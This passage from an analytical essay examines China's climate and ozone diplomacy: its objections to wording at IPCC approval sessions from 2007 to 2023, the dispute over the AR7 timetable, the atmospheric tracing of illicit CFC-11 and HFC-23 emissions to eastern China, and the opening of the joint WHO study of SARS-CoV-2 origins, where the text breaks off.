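The timing of China's first serious measures suggests that concerns about energy came first. From 2002, China's energy use grew faster than its economy, which was alarming for a country that needed more imported fuel each year. In its plan for 2006–2010, the government responded by setting a target for energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, and judging local officials partly by it. That plan began a year before the Expert Committee existed. The carbon intensity target that China later accepted extended this policy. Ding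 and his colleagues may have helped turn an energy target into a carbon one, but officials would have wanted the energy savings anyway.

Smog gave the leadership a more visible reason to burn less coal, and by 2013 city residents' anger about it had become a political problem. China also became the largest maker of solar panels and batteries, so strict climate policy abroad created customers for its factories, as the ozone treaty had created a market for DuPont's CFC substitutes. This economic reason was much stronger in 2020 than in 2007, when the industries were small.

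Diplomatic embarrassment could also influence China's conduct at home and abroad. Many governments blamed China for the poor outcome at Copenhagen, and Dialogue Earth's *Copenhagen to Paris* reports that Beijing gradually raised climate policy to a national strategy afterwards. From 2010, Xie met foreign organisations and NGOs at the talks to explain China's position. The 2020 pledge came when the United States was about to leave the Paris Agreement, which made China look good by comparison.

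Rivalry between ministries also matters. Conrad (2010) argues that Chinese climate policy results from bargaining between parts of the bureaucracy, and that their relative power almost entirely determines the outcome. The NDRC, which held the climate portfolio until 2018, was also responsible for growth and energy, so it had strong reason to favour measures that served all three. He's models could provide advice on such measures, which may explain why energy modellers gained influence as the climate portfolio became more important.

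These explanations are compatible with expert influence. Scientists told the government that emissions were dangerous, and concerns about energy security and smog made it easier to act on the warning. Cases where these motives conflict help show which takes priority. Plants that turn coal into gas can reduce smog in distant cities and replace imported fuel, but they raise carbon emissions overall. A government that put climate science first would avoid such plants, and China has built several. After power shortages in 2021, a year into the neutrality pledge, it also approved many new coal-fired power stations. The approvals did not breach the pledge, which allows emissions to rise until the peak, but they suggest that the leadership still puts energy security ahead of lower emissions when the two conflict.

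## Records of disputes over wording in IPCC sessions

Outsiders can learn a good deal about how China's diplomats react to climate findings, though they can't observe its ministers' reactions. A delegation that objects to a sentence in a Summary for Policymakers must do so at an approval session, in front of the authors and the other governments. Many of these objections have become public, and they show which findings the Chinese government thought worth resisting.

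### Sources for closed meetings

The most detailed accounts come from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that attends UN environmental talks. Its *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007) covers a session in Brussels and names the countries that spoke on most of the disputed sentences. But it condenses a week of argument into a few pages. It often gives only the agreed text for points settled in side meetings, and it seldom explains why a delegation wanted a change unless the delegate gave a reason.

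The IPCC publishes governments' written comments on drafts, which give their exact words. But it removed country names from most comments on the 2014 mitigation summary, as Hannah Hughes notes in *The Politics of Approval*, a study of how delegations, authors and co-chairs settle the text. The comments also predate the session, so they show what a government wanted before bargaining began but not what it accepted.

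Authors who attended a session can describe its tone and the pressure on participants, but they were also defending their own text and don't always agree about what they saw. Two who helped write the 2013 report gave rather different accounts of the Chinese delegation.

Anyone can compare a draft with the approved summary and find changes that no observer reported, but the comparison won't show who asked for them or why. Some cuts may have had no political motive. After the Brussels session, co-chair Martin Parry said parts of the document were cut because there wasn't enough time to work through them, according to the Associated Press report in Fox News' *Scientists*.

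### Brussels 2007: "high" or "very high" confidence

Governments met in Brussels in April 2007 to approve Working Group II's summary on the impacts of climate change. The draft stated with "very high confidence" that regional climate changes, particularly rising temperatures, were affecting many natural systems on all continents and in some oceans. China, supported by Saudi Arabia, asked for "high confidence" instead. On the report's confidence scale, this would have lowered the stated chance of being right from at least nine in ten to about eight in ten.

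France, Austria, Belgium, Britain, the United States, Germany and Canada all opposed changing the authors' assessment. The authors explained that several independent lines of evidence, each deserving high confidence by itself, led to the same conclusion, so they trusted the conclusion more than any single line. This reasoning is sound if the lines really are independent. If two findings each have a two-in-ten chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are wrong is only one in 25.

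The same summary acknowledged a "marked scarcity" of data from developing countries, which gave scientific grounds for questioning a claim about all continents. But Earth Negotiations Bulletin doesn't record China making that argument. China's delegate said that scientists in his delegation disagreed with the authors. When Britain offered to replace the confidence term with a likelihood term, "very likely", China rejected that too.

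The full meeting took up the dispute again early on the last morning. The authors said that if "very" was deleted, they wanted a footnote recording their disagreement. They said no government had questioned sound and widely used methods in this way before, and asked the meeting to record a formal protest. One of them, Cynthia Rosenzweig of NASA, walked out and later came back. The United States then suggested deleting the confidence term and keeping the rest of the sentence. Japan asked for the footnote, and the authors strongly supported this. The final text had neither the term nor the footnote.

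China therefore didn't get the wording it had asked for, though it did keep the authors' judgement out of the summary. Oddly, a reader unaware of the dispute could easily take the approved sentence as more certain than the draft, because it states without qualification that observational evidence shows many natural systems being affected.

The deadline helped the objectors. Delegates didn't reach the last two of the summary's five sections until after ten o'clock on the final night, and the interpreters went home at two in the morning. Under a consensus rule, two delegations that would not give way could hold up everyone else. Fox News reports that Russia and the United States also took advantage of this at times.

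The American delegation intervened more often than China's in the part of the summary on observed impacts. It wanted "emerging evidence" in place of "high confidence" for changes in rivers and lakes, and delegates combined the two phrases. It also had a reference to rising carbon dioxide removed from a passage on plants and animals. Not all its requests weakened the text, since delegates also accepted its proposal to mention "substantial new evidence" of changes in seas and fresh water.

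### The carbon budget in 2013

The next dispute was over the physical science summary from Working Group I, which Qin Dahe, the former head of China's weather service, co-chaired at the time. The draft included a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that humans can ever emit while keeping warming below a given level. It is based on the finding that warming rises roughly in proportion to cumulative emissions, regardless of when they occur. The budget for a good chance of staying below 2°C was about 1,000 gigatonnes of carbon, more than half of which had already been emitted.

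China's written comments described the carbon budget as an argument "with much uncertainty" that was unsuitable as a key conclusion. The government asked the authors to remove it from both the Summary for Policymakers and the longer Technical Summary. Yeo reports in *Chinese government objected to scientists including carbon budget in IPCC Summary* that the authors refused, replying that the concept was well established in the peer-reviewed literature and an "integral component" of the report. The budget stayed in the approved text.

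Chinese delegates raised the subject again when governments met in Stockholm in September 2013. Mat Collins, a lead author from Britain's Met Office, recalled that China led much of the debate and that its officials asked how the relationship between emissions and temperature could be so simple. Piers Forster, another author, said the Chinese had only ever asked for clarification and had not challenged the science. Both accounts may be accurate, since a delegate can express doubt by asking a question. China accepted the text after the authors answered, which it had not done in Brussels.

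Uncertainty was probably not China's only reason, because Chinese experts had proposed their own carbon budget, which would have given China a large share. The IPCC's figure was a single global limit, not divided among countries. Yeo puts China's share of historical responsibility at about 8%, compared with 20% for the United States, but China was by then the largest annual emitter and would use up the remaining budget faster than any other country. A government in that position might well welcome a budget divided by its own formula but dislike an undivided one. This is an inference from China's interests, and the experts who wrote the proposal may not have been the officials who wrote the comments.

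Others found the budget awkward too. The United States wanted each country to choose its own reductions. Christiana Figueres, who then led the UN's climate work, said that basing a treaty on the budget would be politically very difficult.

At the same session, Saudi Arabia went much further than China. Its delegation called the statement that warming is unequivocal "alarmist", objected to telling policymakers that carbon dioxide drives warming, and wanted a mention of a 15-year pause in warming. With Russian support, it also tried to delete all the text on the scenario with the deepest emission cuts. King reports in *Saudi efforts to weaken IPCC report in Stockholm exposed* that the attempts to remove or soften these findings failed, but cautions that the influence of the Saudi protests is hard to measure without a detailed transcript. China had backed Saudi Arabia at earlier IPCC meetings,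 but the Saudis had less support in Stockholm.

### Berlin 2014: which countries belong together

Working Group III's summary on mitigation went to governments in Berlin in April 2014, while they were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The 1992 climate convention gives heavier duties to the developed countries, which it lists in Annex I. The draft summary also grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had changed. This separated China, which the World Bank classed as upper-middle-income, from the poorest countries and put it in the group whose emissions had grown fastest.

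China's comments on the final draft are among the few that still carry a country's name. The government complained that the summary "fails to provide" conclusions about cumulative past emissions and emissions per person, and that it highlighted recent annual emissions "in a selective manner". It said that the section on trends neglected longer trends and stressed the years 2000 to 2010, a period in which the trend is highly sensitive to the choice of start and end years. It also wanted figures for cumulative emissions per person in five world regions, which would have grouped China with the rest of developing Asia.

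Developed countries wanted changes in the opposite direction. One objected to the draft's statement that developed countries bear much of the causal responsibility for climate change. It called the statement biased because developing countries had produced 48% of cumulative emissions between 1850 and 2010. Another complained that the summary left out the finding that Asian coal use had driven up global emissions since at least 2001. A third said that groupings such as "developed" and "developing" were too broad to be useful, and asked for information on major economies instead.

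These comments dispute almost no measurements. China's emissions had risen very quickly since 2000, and its emissions per person over the previous century were low. Which of these facts belonged in a summary of about 30 pages depended on what readers were meant to conclude about who should cut emissions. Litfin's point about framing in the ozone talks applies well here, since each side could make its case with accurate numbers.

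The delegates could not agree on the figures showing emissions by income group, so they dropped them from the summary, though the figures remained in the underlying report. Developing countries, including China, had the most to gain from the omission, but China's written comment is not enough to establish how much it contributed to the result.

*The Politics of Approval* treats the Berlin dispute as an example of a wider imbalance. Fourteen countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries in the fifth and sixth assessments, and the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied 34%. Hughes argues that approval is where developing countries can contest an account of climate change written largely by scientists from rich countries. On this account, a request for "balance" can be a fair complaint about which countries the drafters came from.

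That defence is stronger for some countries than for others. Hughes notes that a delegation must bring arguments drawn from reports of more than a thousand pages each, and that governments without a national review can make only general remarks. China runs large reviews of IPCC drafts. It was one of the ten governments that commented most on the first draft of Working Group I's 2007 summary, and the other nine were all developed countries. So China has the means to contest a text in detail, unlike most of the developing countries it speaks alongside.

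### Interlaken 2023: emission cuts by 2035

In March 2023 governments met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the summary of the sixth assessment's Synthesis Report. According to the draft, an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C required greenhouse gas emissions to fall by 60% between 2019 and 2035, and carbon dioxide emissions by 65%. China persuaded the meeting to delete these figures from the text but agreed that they could appear in a chart beside it. Millan and Roston give this account in *How China, US, Norway Played Down a Critical UN Climate Document*, drawing on Earth Negotiations Bulletin's report of the session.

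Millan and Roston give no reason for the objection, and the Chinese foreign ministry did not immediately answer their request for comment. The figures were inconvenient for China, whose main pledges, to reach peak emissions before 2030 and carbon neutrality by 2060, left open how fast it would cut in between. Governments were due to announce their next climate targets, for 2035, within about two years, and a sentence calling for a 60% global cut by that year would have given critics a standard against which to judge China's target.

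IPCC figures had been used in this way before. The 2007 mitigation report included a table of how far developed and developing countries might each need to limit emissions. Negotiators took it into that year's climate talks in Bali, where it became known as the "Bali Box". Hughes notes that governments eventually rejected its approach, after it had shaped their discussions. China's delegates would have known that a number in an IPCC summary can be used in negotiations within months.

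Moving a number from a sentence to a chart loses less than deleting it, because readers can still find it in the chart and every government has still approved it. But journalists and ministers are more likely to quote a sentence, which is presumably why the delegation sought the change.

Other countries were just as active in Interlaken:

- Norway had a call for "deep, rapid, and sustained" emission cuts reduced to "strong" ones. A Norwegian official said that other parts of the document covered the urgency well enough.
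- Saudi Arabia "strongly opposed" a sentence naming fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. It also objected to several mentions of the difficulties facing carbon removal technology, of which one survived.
- The United States opposed a request from India, Bolivia and China to present technology transfer as one of the things that determine how fast emissions fall.

Both of China's interventions concerned the burden of cutting emissions. China resisted a figure that could be used to demand more from it, and supported a sentence that could be used to press rich countries to do more.

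The session ran well over time. Delegates who couldn't afford to stay went home, and by the end nobody from Africa or South America was in the room. Those who remained agreed to change as little as possible, since many thought it unfair to alter important information with so many delegates absent. When a session overruns, a government that can keep its full team there has an advantage, regardless of the quality of its arguments.

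### The seventh assessment's timetable

Governments now disagree over when the reports should be finished. As with the disputes over wording, the outcome affects which findings negotiators will have, in this case when they review progress in 2028. A draft schedule would complete all three Working Group reports in time for that review. According to Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report*, China was one of four countries that led a dozen developing nations in opposing a fast timetable in August 2024.

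China hosted the next session, in Hangzhou in February and March 2025. In *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*, Keating, McSweeney and Tandon (2025) report that China wanted a later deadline and that its supporters warned of "compression in the timeline", which could exclude scientists from developing countries. Italy and Ireland suggested an extra month. Those who wanted a later deadline replied that a month or two was not enough and proposed finishing the physical science report in July 2028, the impacts report in December and the mitigation report in April 2029. The meeting ran more than 30 hours late and left the dates undecided, but it agreed the reports' outlines and let the authors begin work.

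China sided with the objectors on some issues in Hangzhou, but it joined Britain, Canada and about 17 other countries in supporting plain-language overviews of the chapters. Algeria, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia blocked the overviews.

A compromise with longer timelines failed in Lima in October 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025). In Bangkok in March 2026, China was one of the countries that objected when the timetable was missing from the provisional agenda, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*. A government that only wanted to leave the issue unresolved would have had no need to object, so China may have preferred a firm later date to an indefinite delay, during which the authors would carry on at the faster pace.

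The session in Addis Ababa in October 2026 narrowed the choice to four options, which Bomzan lists. Governments are due to make the final decisions of the review in November 2028.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation | Reports ready by November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
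| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

All four options deliver the physical science report before the review ends, so nobody is now insisting on a schedule that would keep the latest evidence of warming from the negotiators. That report normally comes first, so the agreement on its timing may not mean much. The disagreement is over the reports on damage and on emission cuts, which bear most directly on who should pay and who should act.

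The stated reason for delay has some merit. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said after the Hangzhou session that the governments opposed needed time to review drafts and were not trying to keep the reports out of the political process. Kenya's representative has made a similar argument on behalf of scientists from poorer countries.

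But the reason fits Kenya better than China. The group of least developed countries, whose members have the fewest scientists and officials to spare, wants the reports in time for 2028 and deplored the failure in Addis Ababa. Zambia suggested that the IPCC could protect these countries' participation by keeping the review periods from overlapping. *İklim bilimini rehin almak* (2026), an opinion article in Bianet by a climate scientist who has been involved in the IPCC for over 30 years, cites researchers who think China and India have enough modelling capacity to meet the 2028 dates comfortably.

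Accounts differ on how hard China is pushing for later publication. ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) carries an AFP report from the opening day in Addis Ababa that names China, Saudi Arabia and India as wanting publication in 2029. It adds that China is reportedly considering a bid to host the 2028 climate conference. Carbon Brief lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia as the loudest advocates of delay, but not China. According to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026), Earth Negotiations Bulletin listed eight countries that backed 2029 for the second and third reports, and China was not among them.

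A month later China again asked for 2029, this time at the UN climate conference in Antalya, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *À la Cop 31, les efforts climatique plient face au lobby* (2026). The most likely explanation is that China favours delay and is content to let others argue for it. The Antalya conference ended without a final text. Governments had still not agreed on the timetable or the budget when they resumed the IPCC session online on 1 December, New Vision's *Scientists urge end to impasse over UN climate reports* (2026) reports. More than 200 of the authors have said they will keep to the planned schedule regardless.

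### Do delegations weaken the science?

A common view of these sessions is that scientists write an honest summary and diplomats then weaken it. The best evidence for this view comes from the Brussels session. The Associated Press compared the scientists' draft with the approved summary and found that "hundreds of millions" of potential flood victims had been changed to "many millions". The approved summary also omitted a statement that warming could put up to 120 million people at risk of hunger.

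That comparison covers one unusually bitter session, and the reporters chose the most striking changes. In 2016, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive versions of the fifth assessment's summaries more systematically. They found that government review and approval generally made the text longer. So delegations don't mainly delete text, but length is a poor measure of how strongly a summary states its findings. Added words may explain a finding better or obscure it with qualifications, and losing a single figure, as happened in Berlin, can matter more than adding a page of text.

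The authors' presence limits what governments can write. John Stone, a Canadian scientist who took part in the IPCC's work, told a parliamentary committee in Ottawa that governments "are not allowed to write anything there that the scientists do not agree with", in testimony published by openparliament.ca. This protects well against false statements but poorly against omissions. In Brussels the authors could stop China from inserting "high confidence" but could not make it accept "very high", and the same was true of the income groups in Berlin.

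Findings that delegates remove from a summary usually remain elsewhere in the report. The 2007 Technical Summary kept a projection that warming could add between 140 million and 1 billion people to the world's hungry by 2080, and Rosenzweig said it contained "the real facts". But few people read beyond the main summary, and authors told Hughes that almost nobody reads a whole chapter except reviewers, other scientists and students. Ministers are therefore unlikely to see a finding that the summary omits, although researchers can still look it up.

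These disputes seem to have done real but limited damage to the reports. The headline findings on warming and its causes survived determined Saudi opposition in Stockholm, and the carbon budget survived opposition from China. Governments have had more success in disputes over confidence terms, comparisons between countries and figures that imply a target.

Governments disputed wording from the first IPCC assessment onward, and China was not prominent in the early disputes. According to the accounts Hughes cites, when governments met to approve that assessment in 1990, the United States wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, the Soviet Union wanted the possible benefits to farming included, and Brazil brought a new study disputing the report's account of deforestation. The meeting ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other around the podium.

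### Does approval bind governments?

Yvo de Boer, the UN's top climate official in 2007, defended the Brussels compromise. He said that if the scientists' wording had stayed, some countries would not have accepted the science in the document or considered themselves bound by it. With the wording changed, he said, "in exchange the countries are bound to this". Stone made a similar point to the Canadian committee, saying that by the end of a session every government present has agreed that the summary is an adequate and balanced account of current knowledge.

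De Boer was right that refusal was a real possibility, since several developing countries had refused to join a consensus text in 1990. An agreed summary is also useful because a negotiator facing a Chinese official can cite a sentence that the official's government approved, without having to argue the science again.

China's later conduct mostly fits this account. In 2008, a year after approving Working Group I's summary, it put that report's warming figures at the front of its white paper on climate policy. The Interlaken figures are a stronger test because China had tried to keep them out of sight. In December 2023 the UN climate conference in Dubai adopted a decision recognising that holding warming to 1.5°C requires a 60% cut in global greenhouse gas emissions by 2035. China joined that consensus nine months after having the same number removed from the Interlaken text. It had already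 accepted the figure in the chart, so disputing it would have been hard.

None of this proves that China later accepted the figures because governments had approved them. China might have used the same figures if scientists had published them without consulting any government. The parties to the Montreal Protocol act on ozone assessments that no delegation approves line by line, so governments can rely on a report without such approval. The Dubai decision also set no specific target for China, which made its figure easier for China to recognise.

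The United States is the clearest counterexample to the idea that approving IPCC summaries binds a government. Its delegations approved them for more than three decades, and in 2026 its president ordered the government out of the panel. Approval evidently creates an expectation of consistency, but that expectation matters mainly to governments that want others to take their word. China wants a reputation as a responsible participant in climate diplomacy, so it probably feels the expectation more than the Trump administration did.

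The fights over wording are some evidence that approval matters. A government that expected to ignore a summary would have no reason to have its delegates argue all night over a single word. The timetable dispute suggests the same, since several countries have argued for nearly three years over whether reports should arrive a few months before or after a conference. They may fear the publicity more than the commitment, but either way they expect the reports to make it harder to refuse something.

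### Evidence and responsibility

A delegation can object that a finding isn't well supported, or that a well-supported finding is presented in a way that puts too much of the burden on its country. The difference matters for judging China's cooperation, because a government that disputes the evidence hasn't accepted the problem, while one that disputes responsibility may have accepted it and be bargaining over its share.

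Most of China's recorded objections were about responsibility. In Berlin it asked for emissions to be accounted for differently but did not deny that they were a problem. In Interlaken it opposed a figure that implied a target and supported a sentence on technology that implied a duty for others. These positions closely resemble its stance in the 1989 ozone talks.

Brussels is the exception, because China disputed how sure the authors were about something already happening in nature, in a sentence that mentioned neither countries nor costs. Nobody has published the delegation's instructions, so it is not possible to say whether it honestly doubted the science or thought that weaker evidence of harm would mean weaker demands for action. The carbon budget dispute falls between Brussels and the other cases, since China cited uncertainty but had an obvious interest in how the remaining emissions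 would be shared out.

In Stockholm, Saudi delegates attacked the basic findings that the climate has clearly warmed and that carbon dioxide is driving the change. There is no record of China doing this in any of the five disputes, although the two countries worked together in Brussels.

These five disputes are a small and biased sample, because reporters chose them for their drama. An approval session contains hundreds of smaller exchanges, in which China may have behaved differently. Its objections to evidence may also be under-reported, since they are often technical and delegates may settle them quietly. Still, the change between 2007 and 2013 is suggestive. In Brussels in 2007, China would not yield to the authors on a point of evidence, but in 2013 it questioned the authors at length and then accepted their answer. By then China also had a national climate programme, a committee of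 climate experts and its own carbon intensity target. Any of these could explain the change just as well as its longer experience of the IPCC.

Chinese scientists appear in these records mainly as a resource for their government. In Brussels the delegation cited its own scientists to argue against the authors, and China's detailed complaint before the Berlin session about flows, stocks and regions clearly came from people who knew the literature. The expertise China gained by participating probably made it better at objecting. It may also have made its objections more precise and easier to answer, because a delegation that understands a finding can accept it and argue about its consequences.

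## Two cases where the evidence concerned events inside China

Two recent investigations examined events at particular places in China, whereas most of the findings that China's climate and ozone diplomats have argued over describe the whole world. In the first, foreign scientists traced a banned gas, CFC-11, to two eastern provinces, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen by about two-thirds. In the second, experts working with the World Health Organization (WHO) looked for the origin of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, but China has still not given them much of the data they asked for.

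### How scientists located the CFC-11

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol banned its production worldwide from 2010, and governments reported that they had complied. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaks the gas. Scientists expected the amount in the air to fall faster each year as this leakage shrank, but by 2013 the decline had slowed.

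Stephen Montzka of NOAA raised the puzzle at a conference in 2016, when a change in air circulation still seemed a possible explanation. In May 2018 he and his colleagues concluded in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, give or take 5,000. Using measurements from stations far from any factory, they added the yearly change in the amount of CFC-11 in the air to the estimated amount the atmosphere destroys each year. This method gives a global total but doesn't show which country is responsible. Other evidence in the data suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

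To find the source, researchers needed stations close enough to catch pollution before it dispersed. Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, in the far south of Japan, were well placed. Members of the team describe the work in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*. The stations recorded a steady background level, with spikes when air from nearby industrial regions passed over, and these spikes had grown since 2013. The researchers then used weather data to simulate the path each plume had taken. With enough plumes from different directions, they could work out which pattern of emissions best matched the measurements.

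Their 2019 paper found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The total increase from eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise.

A calculation like this depends on the wind model and on the researchers' starting assumptions about emissions. For a 2021 update, a team led by Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University in South Korea ran four separate models and tried two starting assumptions, one that spread emissions evenly over the land and one that distributed them by population. The results agreed, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain the finding. But the stations can detect emissions from only part of the country, an area with about 35% of China's population.

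Demolishing old buildings also releases CFC-11, so high emissions alone don't prove that anyone was making it. The 2021 work therefore looked at carbon tetrachloride, which factories use to make CFC-11, and CFC-12, which they usually produce alongside it. Emissions of both from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013 and then dropped, which suggests that factories had resumed making CFC-11 and later cut production. For carbon tetrachloride, the team compared its results with an inventory co-written by Hu Jianxin, the Peking University scientist who had planned much of China's phase-out.

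### China's share of the rise and the fall

NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) gives these estimates, here converted to tonnes a year:

| | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| Years of high emissions | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |
| Rise | 13,000 ± 7,000 | 7,000 ± 4,000 |
| Fall | 17,000 ± 7,000 | 10,000 ± 3,000 |

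Subtracting one row from another doesn't give exactly the rise and fall shown, because of rounding and because the scientists estimated the changes separately.

Eastern China's share was about 54% of the rise (7 divided by 13) and about 59% of the fall (10 divided by 17). Both shares are very uncertain. If the errors in the Chinese and global figures are independent, the share of the rise could be off by about 42 percentage points in either direction, and the share of the fall by about 30. NOAA's figure for the fall is 60%, plus or minus 30. Eastern China was probably the largest single source of both changes, but its shares should be stated no more precisely than "about half".

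The periods also differ, because the Chinese figure for the high-emission years averages 2014–2017, while the global fall is measured from an average that includes 2018. This has little effect on the calculation above, since global emissions in 2018 were about as high as in the previous four years. Measuring the fall from 2018 alone, however, changes eastern China's share of it considerably, because the region's emissions had by then already dropped to somewhere between their earlier level and that of 2019. If they were halfway, at 10,000 tonnes, they fell by 5,000 tonnes from 2018 to 2019, little more than a quarter of the global fall of 18,000 tonnes.

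Nobody has identified the source of the rest of the rise and fall. It may have been other countries, or parts of China that the two stations can't monitor.

The return to the old level was also not a full success, because emissions should have fallen well below it as old foam ran out of gas. NOAA estimates that in 2019 the world was still emitting between 2,000 and 24,000 tonnes more than it would have without the illegal production. Some of this excess will last for years even if every factory has stopped, because foam made with the illegal gas had added about 75,000 tonnes (range 46,000 to 112,000) to the stock still to leak out in eastern China.

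### Inspections and the treaty's response

The first reports from inside China came within months of Montzka's paper. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London and Washington, sent people undercover to Chinese factories and reported in July 2018 that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11. *The New York Times* found similar evidence in Shandong. Neither could establish how much gas was involved. The scientists' best guess at a motive was cost, since supplies of HCFCs, the first substitutes, were restricted in 2013 and some foam makers may have gone back to the banned chemical rather than pay for newer ones.

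China's authorities promised to crack down on any illegal production. The environment ministry inspected more than 1,000 firms in 2018 but reported finding CFC-11 at only a handful of them, which was hard to reconcile with a rise of 7,000 tonnes a year. The ministry therefore accepted that illegal production was happening before it accepted how large the problem was, and it kept looking for offenders after foreign scientists had published a larger estimate.

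The enforcement seems to have worked. A. R. Ravishankara, an atmospheric scientist who did not work on either 2021 paper, told Science News that China had clearly acted, because the effect showed up in air measurements. Montzka said in Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* that his group had raised "a red flag" and had since seen big changes.

Some factories may have cut back before the problem became public in May 2018. Emissions of the two related chemicals fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, and the 2021 analysis dates the drop in production to 2017 and 2018. China was running a separate campaign against air pollution in Hebei and Shandong in 2017, and its inspectors could have closed illegal plants regardless of what they made. Annual figures can't separate the effect of that campaign from the effect of the foreign evidence. The foreign evidence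 probably explains why the decline continued and why the government took up CFC-11 in particular, but it may not have started the decline.

In November 2018, the treaty's parties asked the science and technology panels to report on the unexpected emissions, and a task force of the technology panel did so the next year. The committee that runs the Multilateral Fund, which had paid China to close its CFC plants, also received reports on China's monitoring and enforcement. These procedures let the Chinese government account for the problem without first being declared in breach of the treaty. Other countries could check its account because the stations at Gosan and Hateruma were still running.

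The first evidence came from measurement networks and a journal article, and the panels assessed it afterwards, so Chinese membership of the panels did not contribute to the discovery. Chinese experts on the panels may have helped their government understand or accept the finding, but the published record doesn't show this.

### HFC-23 and the gaps in monitoring

The same method has since revealed another, much longer-lasting discrepancy, this time involving HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to limit releases of HFC-23. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, a study in *Communications Earth & Environment* attributed 40% of the world's HFC-23 emissions to eastern China.

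In 2025 the science and technology panels told governments that there was atmospheric evidence of 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes of emissions beyond what reports and estimates from industry could explain. They had found no new source to account for the gap. The technology panel noted that a UN market in credits for destroying HFC-23 had ended in 2015, around the time the gap opened, but said that any link would be speculative.

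At the November 2025 meeting of the parties in Nairobi, one delegation proposed asking the panels for more detail on the discrepancy "in Eastern China that began around 2015". Delegates disagreed strongly about whether a decision should mention any region, and they removed the words, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). In the final text, the parties ask for more analysis of the global discrepancy and invite countries to examine their own emissions "as appropriate". China was probably among the delegations that objected, but this is an inference, because the Bulletin doesn't name them.

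The argument resembles those at IPCC approval sessions, where governments have also preferred general findings to ones that single out a country. Here, however, the deletion did not suppress the regional figure, because scientists had already published it, and they can publish the next one without the parties' permission.

HFC-23 was still on the agenda when the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026). KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the discrepancy remained a concern there.

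The CFC-11 affair also left a second problem unresolved, the shortage of monitoring stations. If the factories had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south, or in India, Russia or most of Africa, the scientists could not have located them. In Nairobi the parties set aside $100,000 to continue evaluating possible sites. By July 2026 their advisers had identified ten locations in southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and central South America. Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had expressed interest in hosting stations. The Multilateral Fund had agreed to pay for pilot projects, and the European Union was trying to raise €4.5 million.

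Governments have understood that such stations can detect a country's emissions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records Saudi Arabia and India insisting that stations are voluntary and would not be used for policing or enforcement. Iran asked whether neighbouring countries would have to agree to a station that could detect their emissions. If such consent were required, a country could block evidence about itself, and South Korea might have needed China's permission to publish its measurements from Gosan.

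China's delegation took a milder position and asked for steady, predictable funding. China is also setting up a large monitoring station and a calibration facility. These could help cover parts of the country that Gosan and Hateruma miss, and the advisers list data sharing among the things a successful station needs. But China will decide whether foreigners see the raw measurements, so the new station will be a weaker check on the government than the ones in Korea and Japan.

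### The joint study of the origins of SARS-CoV-2

Doctors in Wuhan identified the first known cases of Covid-19 in December 2019. In May 2020 WHO's member states, meeting as the World Health Assembly, asked the organisation to work with countries to find the virus's animal source and how it had reached people. China supported the resolution. WHO has no power to enter a country and investigate, so it had to negotiate access. The terms it agreed with the Chinese government left most of the early research to Chinese scientists. Foreign experts would review that work and plan further studies with them.

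The joint team had 17 Chinese and 17 international members. Liang Wannian, who headed the National Health Commission's expert panel on Covid-19, led the Chinese side, and Peter Ben Embarek, a WHO food safety scientist, led the international side. WHO selected the international members, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2021 that China had secured a veto over them. The only member based in the United States was Peter Daszak, whose organisation had funded research on bat viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. He knew the subject and the people well, but he had an obvious interest in the answer to one of the team's questions.

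The international experts arrived in Wuhan in January 2021 and stayed for four weeks, two of them in quarantine. The report, *WHO-convened Global Study of Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021), came out at the end of March and rated four ways in which the virus might have reached people:

- Through an animal that had caught it from another species: likely to very likely.
- Directly from its original animal host, probably a bat: possible to likely.
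- On frozen food or its packaging: possible.
- Through an accident in a laboratory: extremely unlikely.

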